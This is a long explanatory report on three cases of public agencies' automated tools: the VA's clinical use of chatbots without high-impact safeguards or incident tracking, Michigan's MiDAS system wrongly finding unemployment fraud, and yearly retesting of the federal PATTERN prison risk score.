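VA has no way to measure clinical use of the chatbots. It had signed up more than 95,000 people for VA GPT by its 2025 inventory, but it does not know how many used it for patient care. As a rough sign of interest, the inspectors counted the users active over 90 days on two online discussion sites about AI, and found 10,997 on one and 4,835 on the other. Some news outlets reported that more than 15,000 staff were using the chatbots. Bureaucracy Times' *The VA Said Its Chatbots Were Like Search Engines* (2026) points out that this figure is not in the inspectors' report and probably comes from adding the two counts together. VA also has no count of AI-written notes, so it could not calculate an error rate even if it knew about every error.

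VA also cannot identify those notes afterwards, because nothing in a patient's record marks them. Suppose an update made Copilot Chat leave drug doses out of its summaries, and nobody noticed for a month. If the records were marked, VA could list that month's AI-written summaries, check a sample against the original records and warn the clinicians treating those patients. Without marks, it would have to search every record from that month or rely on staff to remember where they had used the chatbot. Saved chats might help if VA could match the chatbot's output to text in the records, but clinicians' edits would make this harder.

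The third gap is in incident reporting. Staff record errors and near misses in the Joint Patient Safety Reporting system, which VHA shares with the Defense Health Agency (2024). The system's list of causes does not include AI. In 2025, VHA's National Center for Patient Safety asked the Defense Health Agency to add it, but they reached no formal decision. A manager might therefore file a wrong dose as a medication error without mentioning that a chatbot had drafted the note.

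Adding AI to the list will help only if the person filing the report knows that AI was involved. A doctor who prescribes the wrong dose because of a colleague's AI-written note may see nothing unusual about the note. The new category will miss many cases unless VA also marks AI-written records. Knowing what data the chatbots were trained on would not fix any of the three gaps.

### Why finding no reports is not reassuring

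The inspectors searched the reporting system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, and found no mention of AI. This may be only weak evidence that AI errors are rare, because staff may not report every error and may seldom name AI as a cause when they do. For example, if 100 reports a year resulted from chatbot errors and each had a 1% chance of mentioning AI, a search of a year's reports would still find no mention about 37% of the time.

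The absence of any reports is suspicious. MeriTalk counts 107 health and medical uses of AI that VA had deployed or was piloting, including a device that helps doctors find growths during colonoscopies. With so many tools, the search should probably have found at least one mention of AI if staff usually named it when it contributed to a problem. It is more likely that the reports omit AI's involvement than that none of the tools ever contributed to an error or a near miss.

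Other reporting systems have the same weakness. Pennsylvania's Patient Safety Authority (2025) found very few reports in its database that named AI as a cause, and warned that it could be missing cases because reporters may not mention AI or the product's name. Many incidents never reach a database. *Patient safety incidents associated with EMR use*, a survey of Swiss physicians, found that they preferred to tell colleagues and supervisors about problems with electronic records rather than file a formal report.

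ECRI, a patient-safety organisation, surveyed 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. Over the past year, 31% had seen an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading. Another 35% were unsure whether they had, which suggests that even specialists have trouble recognising such outputs. Nine percent reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The survey was small and did not focus on VA, so these percentages may not apply to veterans' hospitals.

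### How often a chatbot might be wrong

VA had no error rates of its own, so the inspectors cited an outside study by Elham Asgari and colleagues. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, clinicians in that study checked 12,999 sentences from notes that AI wrote in 18 different set-ups. The AI had hallucinated, or made something up, in 1.47% of the sentences. The clinicians judged 44% of these hallucinations to be major, meaning they could affect diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. The AI also left out 3.45% of the sentences with relevant clinical information, and 17% of those omissions were major.

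A per-sentence error rate can make the problem sound smaller than it is. At the study's rates, about 0.65% of sentences would contain a major hallucination. If these were spread evenly, about 12% of 20-sentence notes would have at least one. Errors probably cluster in some notes, so fewer notes would be affected. Clinicians should also catch some errors before saving a note.

None of this shows how often VA's chatbots are wrong, which depends on VA's own models, prompts and patients. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for studies of AI-written medical summaries, cites published hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. The inspectors' figure is at the very bottom of that range.

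VA could measure how often its 56 shared note-writing prompts produce errors without a huge effort, by running each prompt on 20 mock visits and having clinicians check the 1,120 drafts for invented or missing information. It could then withdraw the prompts that produced the most errors and repeat the test after each update. The inspectors also suggested testing prompts for errors.

### The same work under a different label

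VA did require safeguards for Ambient AI Scribe, which records conversations between clinicians and patients and drafts notes for the medical record. VA classed it as high-impact, the federal category for AI that significantly affects people's rights or safety, and so had to test and monitor it. VA did not put either chatbot in that category, although most of the clinical prompts the inspectors found were for similar work.

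| | Ambient AI Scribe | VA GPT and Copilot Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician provides | A recorded conversation | Text and a prompt |
| Supplier | Outside vendors | VA for VA GPT; Microsoft for Copilot Chat |
| Users | About 4,000 in mid-2026 | More than 95,000 for VA GPT, including non-clinical staff |
| Classed as high-impact | Yes | No |
| Safeguards | Testing before use, an impact assessment, continuing monitoring, training and human oversight | General training and tips on writing prompts |

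The figure for the scribe comes from GovCIO Media's *VA Expands AI Footprint With 367 Use Cases Across Enterprise*. The inspectors listed the scribe's safeguards but did not report the results of the testing or monitoring. So the comparison shows that VA knew what safeguards this kind of work required, but it does not show how well they worked.

After the January memorandum, a VA official said clinicians use AI only as a support tool and staff always make the decisions about care, according to Nextgov/FCW's *VA's AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says*. The high-impact category covers AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision. VA put the scribe in that category even though a clinician decides what to do with its draft, so the official's point might not be enough reason to leave the chatbots out.

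The inspectors' own work shows why VA should classify each use of a chatbot rather than the product. They used Copilot Chat to help review interview transcripts and documents for their report, then checked its output against the originals. They did not consider this use high-impact because AI was not the main basis for their decisions. That seems right, but a clinician's use of the same chatbot to summarise a patient's history before choosing a treatment could still be high-impact. If VA classified each use, every tool that drafted clinical notes would need the same safeguards.

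The case is also evidence that purchasing alone does not explain poor monitoring. VA required monitoring of the scribe, which it bought from vendors, but not of VA GPT, which it built itself. VA may still depend on a supplier for the model behind VA GPT, since its chief AI officer, Charles Worthington, told Congress in 2025 that large language models typically come from big cloud providers. But because VA built the chatbot, it could presumably have asked staff whether each chat concerned a patient, or added a label to text they copied into a record, without renegotiating a contract.

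### The argument for quick access

VA's AI leaders told the inspectors that the chatbots were like search engines and that each user was responsible for using them properly. They had put quick access ahead of safeguards they considered impractical. One said the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". FedScoop's *VA clinical staff rushed to use generative AI without oversight, watchdog finds* notes that this approach fitted M-25-21, the White House memorandum on using AI, which told agencies to remove needless barriers. But the memorandum also requires agencies to manage risks in proportion to the size of those risks.

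Quick access could have large benefits. In its October 2025 AI strategy, VA (2025) estimated that its VA GPT pilot saved each user about 10 hours a month, at a monthly cost of $1.25 per user. If all 95,000 users saved that much, VA would gain 950,000 hours of staff time a month for about $119,000. The real saving is probably smaller, since some people who signed up may rarely use the tool. VA's published estimates of time saved also rely partly on surveys of users, who may not count the time colleagues spend correcting mistakes.

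Delay also carries risks. At a House Committee on Veterans' Affairs hearing, *Advancing VA Care Through Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a congressman asked Worthington whether VA should first improve communication between its hospitals. Worthington replied that "we cannot wait, because AI is here, whether we are ready or not". Clinicians without access to an approved chatbot might enter patients' details into an unapproved one, which would be worse for privacy and no easier to monitor.

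The inspectors replied that the comparison with a search engine was flawed. A search engine finds links to existing pages, whereas these chatbots combine and rewrite material into something new, such as a note drafted from a transcript. That makes their output harder to check, because a sentence in a chatbot's draft may have no source, while a clinician who follows a link can see who wrote the page.

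Making users responsible works better for some tasks than others. A doctor who has just seen a patient can often spot an invented symptom in a draft note, but one who asks for a summary of ten years of records usually wants to avoid reading them all, and so is unlikely to notice that the chatbot has left out an allergy. Even careful users see only their own cases. If a chatbot makes the same mistake in 50 hospitals, each doctor may correct it without anyone at VA learning that it is common.

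The leaders were right that VA could not test every use of a general-purpose chatbot before releasing it, but it could have released the chatbots for administrative work, tested the most common clinical prompts and then approved those that did well. It could also have involved its patient-safety staff from the start. The patient-safety centre's AI lead reported only one meeting with VHA's Digital Health Office about AI, and attempts to cooperate further had not produced a joint working group. Lack of staff may be part of the reason, since VHA's National AI Institute, which helped coordinate AI for health care, had only three people.

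### What VA has promised and done

The inspectors recommended that VHA define which clinical uses of the chatbots it permits and who oversees them, consider applying the scribe's safeguards to the chatbots, and include AI in its patient-safety programmes and train staff to report problems. VHA accepted the first recommendation in principle and the other two in full. It set a target of April 2027 for all three, 15 months after the inspectors' first warning.

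By June, VHA had already given the patient-safety centre a place on the committee that assesses AI, and the centre had supplied safety information for new AI tools. The centre also planned to add an AI category to the next update of the reporting system and to teach staff to recognise AI's part in an incident.

A category alone would tell VA little about what went wrong. *From model failure to system harm* proposes that each AI incident report include the product and version, what the user did with the output, how severe the harm was and, where possible, how many times people had used the tool. VA will especially need the product's name because its hospitals will soon choose between several scribes. Pennic (2026) reports in *Abridge Wins Seat on $775.7M VA Enterprise Contract* that a new five-year contract worth up to $775.72 million lets individual medical centres and regional networks order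 from competing vendors. One of those vendors, Abridge, already operates in more than 75 VA medical centres.

None of the three recommendations explicitly calls for marking AI-written records. VHA's plan includes unspecified "transparency mechanisms", which could include marks. It also includes penalties for inappropriate use of the chatbots. These might deter careless use, but they would also give clinicians a reason to leave the chatbot out of incident reports. The inspectors cite guidance from a health-AI coalition and the body that accredits VA's hospitals. It recommends voluntary, blinded reporting, which would reduce that risk.

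In July 2026 the VA OIG web page for the report still listed all three recommendations as open. John Bartrum, the under secretary for health who signed the plan, left that month, and Lee Payne temporarily replaced him (Kime, 2026, *VA’s top health administrator departs post, temporary replacement named*). Worthington had announced his departure in March, according to Bureaucracy Times. His acting successor, Kimberly McManus, said at a conference in September that "there is risk of not deploying technology" and that more AI tools would arrive soon, according to GovCIO Media's *VA Moves AI Beyond Pilots to Improve Veteran Care*. If VA releases those tools before it finishes the promised safeguards, it may have more AI-written records that it cannot trace.

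## Michigan's unemployment fraud system and the repayment of wrongly accused people

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to accuse tens of thousands of people of fraud. The agency later withdrew most of the accusations. MiDAS was rule-based software bought from vendors, not a model that learned from examples. But few failures of purchased tools are as well documented, because the agency, state auditors and several courts all examined this one, and the repair took years.

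The case also shows that an agency may gain little from knowing how its tool works. MiDAS had no training data for a vendor to withhold, and the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency wrote the rules itself. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's December 2020 ruling in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC* describes the contractors' roles. FAST Enterprises adapted its commercial software under a 2011 contract and coded the agency's rules, known as logic trees. CSG Government Solutions, a consulting company, advised the agency and managed the project.

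### How a mismatch became a debt

The court's account of the process has five steps:

1. MiDAS found a discrepancy between the wages an employer had paid and the benefits a person had claimed. Staff could also open a case, for example when an employer said that a claimant had quit rather than been laid off.
2. MiDAS sent the person a questionnaire. People who had chosen electronic contact got an email telling them to check their online account, and had 10 days to answer. People who used paper had 14.
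3. If no answer came in time, the rules treated the silence as intentional fraud. Some multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even if the person also said the mistake was unintentional.
4. MiDAS issued the finding, usually at night, and sent a bill for the overpaid benefits plus a penalty of two to four times that amount.
5. If the person did not appeal within 30 days, MiDAS sent a demand for payment and then had state and federal tax refunds intercepted. If that did not cover the debt, the agency took money from the person's wages.

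The worst mistake was treating a failure to answer the questionnaire as proof of intent to defraud. Patti Jo Cahoo, who later sued, stopped drawing benefits in June 2013. The questionnaire appeared in her online account in May 2014, when she had little reason to look there. Suppose 1,000 people have mismatched records and 100 of them cheated. If 60% of each group fail to reply, the rule catches 60 cheats and accuses 540 honest people. Only 10% of those accused cheated, the same share the agency could expect from picking names at random.

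Some of the mismatches were also false. CSG had advised the agency to spread a person's earnings evenly over time when the employer did not respond and the claimant gave no credible figures. If a woman earned $7,800 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other seven, this method would put her pay at $600 a week for the whole quarter. She would seem to have been working while she claimed. The agency sent one plaintiff a notice listing earnings of exactly $733.45 in each of 13 weeks. The agency demanded that she repay $4,706 in benefits and pay a penalty of $18,824.

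MiDAS could take a case from the first discrepancy to the seizure of a tax refund without anyone reading it. CSG had recommended that an examiner review each decision the software proposed, but the agency did not build the system that way. The agency also dropped the old questionnaire's warning that failing to reply would lead to a finding of fraud. When staff decided cases, they applied the same logic trees as the software, so they could still decide a case without considering whether the claimant had meant to cheat.

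### What the state found when it checked

The agency reviewed its past fraud findings in stages. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that US Representative Sander Levin of Michigan released the first results in December 2016, covering 22,427 of the 53,633 cases the system had flagged. The agency finished in August 2017, when the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gave figures for every finding that nobody had appealed.

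| Review | Cases examined | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| First results, December 2016 | 22,427 | 93% |
| Final results, decided by computer | 40,195 | 85% |
| Final results, passed to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| Final results, all cases | 62,784 | 70% |

In total, 43,928 findings were reversed, according to *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned*, from the small-business association SBAM. For the automated findings, 85% is a better estimate than the best-known figure, 93%, because it covers nearly twice as many findings. If the final count includes all the earlier cases, the agency reversed about 74% of the automated findings it had not examined in 2016.

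The difference between 85% and 44% does not measure how much the investigators helped, because the cases that reached them may have been more suspicious to begin with. Still, the agency withdrew almost half of the findings that involved an investigator, a very poor result for any process that accuses people of fraud. Human review does little to prevent false accusations if the reviewers have to follow the same bad rule.

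The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. They could still owe the benefits, though not the penalty. In other cases, an employer had reported wages for a whole quarter, and the agency later found that the person had not earned them in the weeks they claimed. The August announcement gives no numbers for either group. But the agency's May 2017 update, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, attributed 72% of the reversals so far among staff-handled cases to averaged quarterly wages. False mismatches may therefore have been more common than the August announcement suggests.

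The agency was also checking its own work, so these figures are not independent ground truth. The results do not measure how much fraud MiDAS missed, because the agency reviewed only the people it had accused.

### The warnings before August 2015

The earliest recorded objection came from inside the agency. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who had once run the agency and later headed its policy unit, testified that he had recommended against the fraud rules and that nobody had acted on his advice. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described this testimony in its later ruling in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, but could not establish when he objected or to which director. If he told Steve Arwood, whom Sharon Moffett-Massey replaced in April 2014, the agency had at least 16 months' warning. Geskey was a defendant, which gave him a reason to emphasise his objections. Another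 official testified that he and Geskey had investigated whether the agency was treating all overpayments as fraud, and had concluded that it was not.

People accused of fraud could appeal, but the backlog of cases waiting for a judge peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). FOX 17 was reporting on the Michigan Auditor General's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS)*, published in February 2016. The audit found that judges had upheld fraud in only 8% of appeals, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017).

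Open Minds calls this a 92% error rate, which is an overstatement because people who know they are innocent are more likely to appeal. But the agency could have counted these results every month at almost no cost, and an 8% rate should have prompted it to check a random sample of findings that nobody had appealed.

Michigan could not rely on appeals alone to correct the errors. Appeals resolved only 4,955 of about 67,700 fraud cases from the period, or 7%. A second audit, in April 2016, found that the unemployment agency had not given accused people proper notice in 2014, so they could not appeal in time.

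Moffett-Massey stopped the automated fraud findings around August 2015, 22 months after they began, because staff told her the system was finding fraud too often. In September the US Department of Labor warned that federal rules required a full investigation before any finding of fraud. She replied that her staff could find no such limit on automation. In November the department formally found that the practice had broken federal rules. Michigan later outlawed fraud findings based solely on a discrepancy identified by a computer.

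### Three separate repairs

Michigan had to fix the MiDAS software, reverse its past decisions and compensate people for the consequences. It completed these steps years apart. Switching off the automated findings protected only people who had not yet been accused, and withdrawing a finding did not make up for a bankruptcy it had caused.

| Date | Event | Repair | Time since October 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
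| August 2015 | Agency stops automated fraud findings | Software | 1 year 10 months |
| December 2016 | First review results | Past decisions | 3 years 2 months |
| August 2017 | Agency completes its review | Past decisions | 3 years 10 months |
| October 2022 | State agrees to a $20 million settlement | Compensation | 9 years |
| January 2024 | Court gives final approval | Compensation | 10 years 3 months |
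| November 2026 | Replacement system fully in use | Software | 13 years 1 month |

In December 2014 the agency told Grant Bauserman, one of the people wrongly accused, that he owed $19,910. He appealed on time, but the hearing office sent the matter back to the agency, which took his tax refund in June 2015. That September the agency declared its findings "null and void", and it later returned his money (*Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency*, Michigan Supreme Court, 2022). A court approved the settlement of his lawsuit more than eight years after the agency withdrew its findings.

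The agency kept collecting from others after it stopped the automated findings. It took $5,983.71 from one plaintiff's tax refunds and wages between May 2014 and July 2016, which was 11 months after those findings stopped. In February 2017 it settled a federal lawsuit, Zynda v. Arwood, and agreed to suspend collection under the automated system. It was then reviewing about 50,000 cases affecting about 40,000 residents, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). By then the state had moved Moffett-Massey to another job.

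### The records behind the reversals

The agency needed its own logic trees and forms to fix the software, and it had those all along. It also needed the case log to find past decisions so that it could reverse them. MiDAS recorded each stage of a case with the name of the employee who had changed it, or the word "batch" if the computer had. The "batch" entries in one plaintiff's log show her cases moving from pending to closed within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. The Department of Veterans Affairs does not mark notes that a chatbot helped to write, so it could not search for them in this way.

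The log showed how the agency had reached a finding, but not whether the finding was right. To check that, reviewers needed the person's earnings for each week of the claim, which an employer's quarterly total did not show. They also needed evidence of intent, which MiDAS could not assess.

Even after the agency found a case, it did not always reach the person involved. In October 2016 it mailed a new decision to the plaintiff whose wages it had been taking, but the letter came back as undeliverable, as several earlier ones had. Since the agency had managed to collect from her pay, asking her employer to pass on a letter would have been a better way to reach her than using an old address.

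After the first review, the agency was refunding $5.4 million to 2,571 people, or about $2,100 each, according to FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016). It had reversed more than 20,000 fraud findings, so it had probably not yet collected money from most of the people it had wrongly accused. By August 2017, it was refunding more than $20.8 million.

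### Bauserman and the $20 million

Refunds returned what the agency had taken but did not compensate people for other harm from being accused, such as legal fees or a ruined credit record. Bauserman and two other claimants sued the state in 2015, arguing that it had taken their property without due process. They spent most of the next seven years establishing their right to sue.

The courts first had to decide whether the plaintiffs had sued in time. In July 2017 the Michigan Court of Appeals ruled that they had not. In April 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court held that the six-month limit ran from the day the state first took a person's money, which allowed Bauserman and Teddy Broe to proceed with their claims but not the third plaintiff, Karl Williams. The ruling still excluded the people whose money the agency had taken earliest. It also did not help people who had gone bankrupt over debts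 the agency never collected.

The second dispute was whether the state could owe damages at all. In July 2022 the Supreme Court ruled four to three that it could, because the ordinary process for appealing benefit decisions was not an adequate remedy. Two of the three dissenters thought only the legislature could create a right to such damages. The third would have kept an older test for such claims, under which she thought the court should not allow damages in this case. The court did not decide whether the agency had violated the constitution, and the state settled three months later, before any trial. Michigan Public (2022) reported that Attorney General Dana Nessel had called the agency's conduct "egregious" while campaigning in 2018, but then continued the state's appeals.

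The Court of Claims approved the settlement on 29 January 2024, with payments due by the end of March, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). Bridge Michigan (2024) reported that about 3,200 people shared the $20 million, an average of $6,250 each before legal fees. Their lawyer, Michael Pitt, said they would all recover more than they had lost, and that those who had suffered a traumatic event would get substantially more.

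The settlement seems a good result for the people it reached. The judge congratulated the lawyers on full recovery for everyone they could "properly represent", given the Supreme Court's limits, according to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024). Fewer people missed out than the gap between the 3,200 people in the settlement and the nearly 44,000 reversed findings suggests, because some people had several findings and many had never paid anything. But nobody has published a count of those who suffered losses and fell outside the settlement.

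Compensation depended on different records from the reversals. The agency's collection records could show what it had taken and when, and the dates determined who had met the deadline. But its files would not show that someone had lost a home or a job offer because of the accusation, so people had to come forward and show this themselves, up to ten years later. This would have been hardest for those who had moved or thrown away their papers.

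### The vendors' share of the blame

Cahoo and four others sued FAST, CSG and several officials in federal court in 2017. The companies argued that the agency alone was responsible because it had set the policies and they had only carried them out. The agency had controlled the logic trees, but responsibility for the notices is less clear. FAST's contract required it to develop the templates, but agency witnesses testified that no vendor's employee had helped write the wording.

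In December 2020 the district court refused to dismiss the claims. It found that the plaintiffs' injuries were "fairly traceable" to both companies, and rejected FAST's argument as a version of "just following orders". The link to CSG was less clear, since advice alone might not have been enough to establish it. But CSG had also managed the project on site and monitored the system's performance, which the judge thought should have alerted it to the problem. In a later ruling, he allowed the claims against the companies to continue because he found enough evidence that they had helped cause the harm.

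"Fairly traceable" is a low standard, and neither ruling ordered the companies to pay anything. The $20 million came from the state. The court had refused to let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone affected, and by 2023 only four of them remained. That June the Sixth Circuit appeals court ruled in favour of Moffett-Massey and Geskey because the procedures used against those four had not violated any clearly established law (*Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, 2023).

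I think the court was right not to release the vendors from the case at that stage, but the agency deserves most of the blame. CSG gave the agency some bad advice, such as averaging wages and overcoming staff's reluctance to find fraud. But it also recommended a human review and a clearer questionnaire, and the agency adopted neither.

### Eleven more years of MiDAS

The agency kept using MiDAS after August 2015 with the automated fraud findings turned off, but the system's programming still contained errors. According to Michigan Capitol Confidential, state auditors later found that the agency had set fraud penalties too low in 49.4% of cases and may have missed the chance to charge another $840 million. The earlier failure had led the agency to demand too much, so an auditor who checked only for excessive penalties would have missed the low ones.

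The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency signed a contract with Deloitte for a replacement system in April 2023, according to its *New, modern computer system coming to UIA with Deloitte contract signing* (2023). It expected the $78 million system, now called MiUI, to be fully working in 2025. By November 2025, it planned to launch the employers' tax functions that December and the benefits functions in summer 2026. The tax functions instead opened in February 2026 and the rest on 9 November, according to Briscoe's *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system* (2026).

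Meanwhile, the agency settled another case about repayment demands, this time over claims filed since March 2020. The $55 million settlement affects more than 23,000 workers, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michiganders benefit from UIA reforms inspired by pandemic era lawsuit* (2025). It received final approval in May 2025, about five years after the earliest of those claims, which is half the time the MiDAS case took.

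State leaders say MiUI will automate routine work so that staff can spend more time on complicated claims. That division is sensible if suspected fraud always counts as complicated. It is too early to tell how well the new system works, but the agency could start by publishing how many of its fraud findings are upheld on appeal. The agency closed for a week before the launch to move current and historical claimants' records into MiUI, according to *Michigan unemployment service to be down for a week beginning Monday afternoon* (Briscoe, 2026). If the old case logs were lost in the move, it will be much harder for anyone who reopens a MiDAS finding to prove that a computer made it.

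## Yearly retesting of the US federal prison risk score

The First Step Act of 2018 requires the US Department of Justice to check its prison risk score every year, whereas Michigan checked its automated fraud findings only after it had stopped making them. The score, PATTERN (Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs), helps determine which federal prisoners can earn earlier release from custody.

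The Justice Department does not depend on a vendor for access to PATTERN. Its research agency hired three researchers to build the tool in 2019 and two others to retest it from 2020, according to the National Institute of Justice's *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021). The department has the training data, the code and the prison records. PATTERN is therefore a good test of how much an agency can find and fix when it has nearly everything it could need.

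### How the score works

PATTERN adds up points for as many as 15 facts about a prisoner, such as age, criminal history, misconduct in prison and courses completed. Men and women each have their own two scales, one for general reoffending and one for violent reoffending. General reoffending means a return to federal custody or any new arrest within three years of release, not counting traffic offences other than drunk or drugged driving. The developers used machine learning to choose the facts and their weights from the records of about 150,000 people released between 2009 and 2013.

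A hypothetical 28-year-old man has five criminal history points, a high-school diploma, an untreated drug problem and no record of violence, escapes or misconduct. On the general scale, he gets 28 points for his age and 16 for his criminal history, and loses 2 for the diploma. His total of 42 makes him medium risk. If he completes one course, he loses another 3 points, and his new total of 39 makes him low risk. Turning 30 would lower his score by 7 points.

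Eligible prisoners earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days of approved courses or activities. Those who stay at minimum or low risk on both scales earn another five days, or about 60 more days a year.

### Waiting three years for the truth

The reviewers must wait until three years after a person's release to know whether a prediction was right. The fourth review, the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024), came out in August 2024 and covers people released in the year to September 2019.

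The Bureau of Prisons began using PATTERN in January 2020, so nobody in the four reviews had a PATTERN score while in prison. The reviewers used old records to calculate the score each person would have had. This is a reasonable way to test whether the score ranks people sensibly, but it cannot show what happens once staff use the score and prisoners respond to it. The reviewers left the first people who had real scores to the fifth review, and warned that the pandemic may have changed arrest patterns in those years.

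Rearrest is also an imperfect ground truth. Police never catch some offenders, and some of the people they arrest are innocent.

A shorter follow-up can give an earlier but rougher result. The third review, the National Institute of Justice's *2022 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2023), measured arrests after one, two and three years. Black men reoffended less often than white men with the same score, by 6.9 percentage points after one year and 5.0 after three. An agency that checked after one year would have seen this gap two years sooner than one that waited for the three-year results.

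### The errors that the reviews exposed

Rhys Hester of Clemson University and Ryan Labrecque of RTI International, a research organisation, carried out the reviews. They began by reading the developers' data and code, and soon found that the department's published scoring tables, which the Bureau of Prisons was using, gave the wrong points for three items and the wrong cut-offs for one scale.

The training data also contained mistakes. The developers had counted joining a course as completing it. They had also counted each day of work in a prison factory as a separate work programme, so two days' work counted the same as two vocational courses. When the reviewers corrected the data and refitted the model, 37 of its 60 possible weights changed.

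They then compared the flawed and corrected versions on the 130,669 people in prison on 28 November 2020. The risk level changed for 14,170 of them, and 5,478 crossed the line between low and medium risk, which affects how much credit they can earn. The flawed version had rated 2,893 of these people too high and 2,585 too low, judged by the corrected version.

The usual measure of accuracy, the area under the curve (AUC), did not reveal this fault. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. A score with an AUC of 0.78 ranks about 78 in 100 such pairs correctly, compared with 50 for a coin toss. The department had reported AUCs of 0.77 to 0.79 for the flawed version, and the corrected version later had about the same. An agency that had tested only the output would probably have passed the tool. This case is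 stronger evidence for the value of training data than the hidden-objective exercise, because nobody had planted the fault and it affected real prisoners.

The department was slow to correct the weights. When it published the review in January 2021, it promised to reassess all 14,170 people. It then amended the review and promised to reassess only the 1,745 people affected by the errors in the scoring tables, because the attorney general had not approved new weights. The corrected model, version 1.3, took effect in April 2022.

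The National Institute of Justice wrote in its review that the errors had not affected anyone's ability to earn credits, because the pandemic had kept prisoners from taking courses. But according to the same review, the Bureau of Prisons used the risk score as one factor in choosing whom to move to home confinement during the pandemic. An error may have kept some prisoners from being moved, but the review does not estimate how many.

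The second review, the National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021), reported a bigger problem with the scores, which staff were adding up by hand. When the Bureau's researchers recalculated them by computer, more than 20% of prisoners had a different risk level. Staff had saved only the final level, so the researchers had to check a sample of paper forms to find the cause. The mismatches were most common in complicated items, such as misconduct and courses. The Bureau automated the scoring in August 2021.

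Finding the hand-scoring errors required the scoring rules and the prisoners' records, but no training data. The errors affected about twice the share of prisoners that the faulty weights did.

In a smaller but longer-lasting discrepancy, the Bureau scores prisoners on a waiting list for high-school equivalency classes as if they were enrolled, which the model's developers did not do. This affected 3,547 of the 37,874 people studied in the third review. It lowers a man's score by one point and a woman's general score by three, which favours prisoners. The fourth review reported the same discrepancy.

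### A stable measure of accuracy

The table gives the AUC of version 1.3 for each group of released prisoners, calculated from their last assessment before release. The second review covered the first three groups, and the third and fourth reviews each added one.

| Year of release | People | Men, general | Men, violent | Women, general | Women, violent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–15 | 74,375 | 0.784 | 0.767 | 0.773 | 0.750 |
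| 2016 | 42,353 | 0.790 | 0.777 | 0.768 | 0.749 |
| 2017 | 38,333 | 0.789 | 0.770 | 0.780 | 0.782 |
| 2018 | 37,874 | 0.780 | 0.769 | 0.779 | 0.767 |
| 2019 | 40,293 | 0.775 | 0.770 | 0.776 | 0.745 |

These are good results for a tool of this kind, and the risk levels separate people well. Among men released in 2019, 10% of those at minimum risk on the general scale reoffended, compared with 31% at low risk, 59% at medium risk and 78% at high risk.

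The violent scales are much less useful than their AUCs suggest. Only 32% of the men rated medium or high risk had a violent arrest within three years. Among the women who had a violent arrest, 76% had been rated minimum or low risk. Of all the women given those ratings, 95% had no violent arrest, but rating every woman low risk would have been about as accurate, since only 5.5% of all the women had one.

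The Act also requires the score to reflect changes that prisoners make. Among men whose general risk level fell during their sentence, 36% reoffended, compared with 47% of those whose level stayed the same and 65% of those whose level rose. This shows that changes in the score help predict reoffending, but not that the courses prevented crime, since men who finish courses may have been less likely to reoffend anyway. About a third of the average fall in men's general scores came from getting older.

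### The differences between racial groups

If PATTERN were equally well calibrated for every group, people with the same score would reoffend at the same rate whatever their race. The next table shows, in percentage points, how far each group's general reoffending rate differed from that of white people of the same sex with the same score. A negative figure means that the score overstated the group's risk.

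| Year of release | Black men | Black women | Hispanic men | Native American men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–15 | −0.5 | −5.8 | −2.1 | +13.7 |
| 2016 | −2.1 | −7.1 | −3.6 | +15.3 |
| 2017 | −3.0 | −6.4 | −3.2 | +14.1 |
| 2018 | −5.0 | −6.9 | −6.0 | +11.4 |
| 2019 | −6.6 | −7.9 | −4.3 | +12.5 |

Only the first figure for Black men is small enough to be due to chance. The gap for Black men grew with each later group of releases, while the AUC for men barely changed. A department that reported only the AUC would have concluded nothing was wrong.

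The violent scale has the opposite fault. It underestimated the risk that Black men released in 2019 would be arrested for a violent offense. Their arrest rate for such offenses was about five percentage points higher than that of white men with the same score.

The steady growth of the gap for Black men looks like drift. The model was trained on data about people released by 2013, and the relationship between people's records and later arrests may have changed since. The National Institute of Justice accepts that changing arrest rates may have influenced the results, but notes that the score already overstated Black women's risk in the data used to build it. Biased records could be another cause. If police used to arrest Black people more readily for the same behaviour, Black people's criminal histories would overstate their risk, and criminal history can add as many as 40 points to the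 score.

The reviewers suggest that records are missing for Native Americans. Until recently, tribal reservations reportedly did not have to send arrest records to the national police database, so some people's criminal histories may look shorter than they are.

### Why the department did not remove them

The reviewers tried to remove the differences by finding the item that contributed most to them, adjusting its points, and then repeating the process. This reduced the bias in some comparisons. But PATTERN overstates risk for some groups and understates it for others, so a change that helps one group can harm another.

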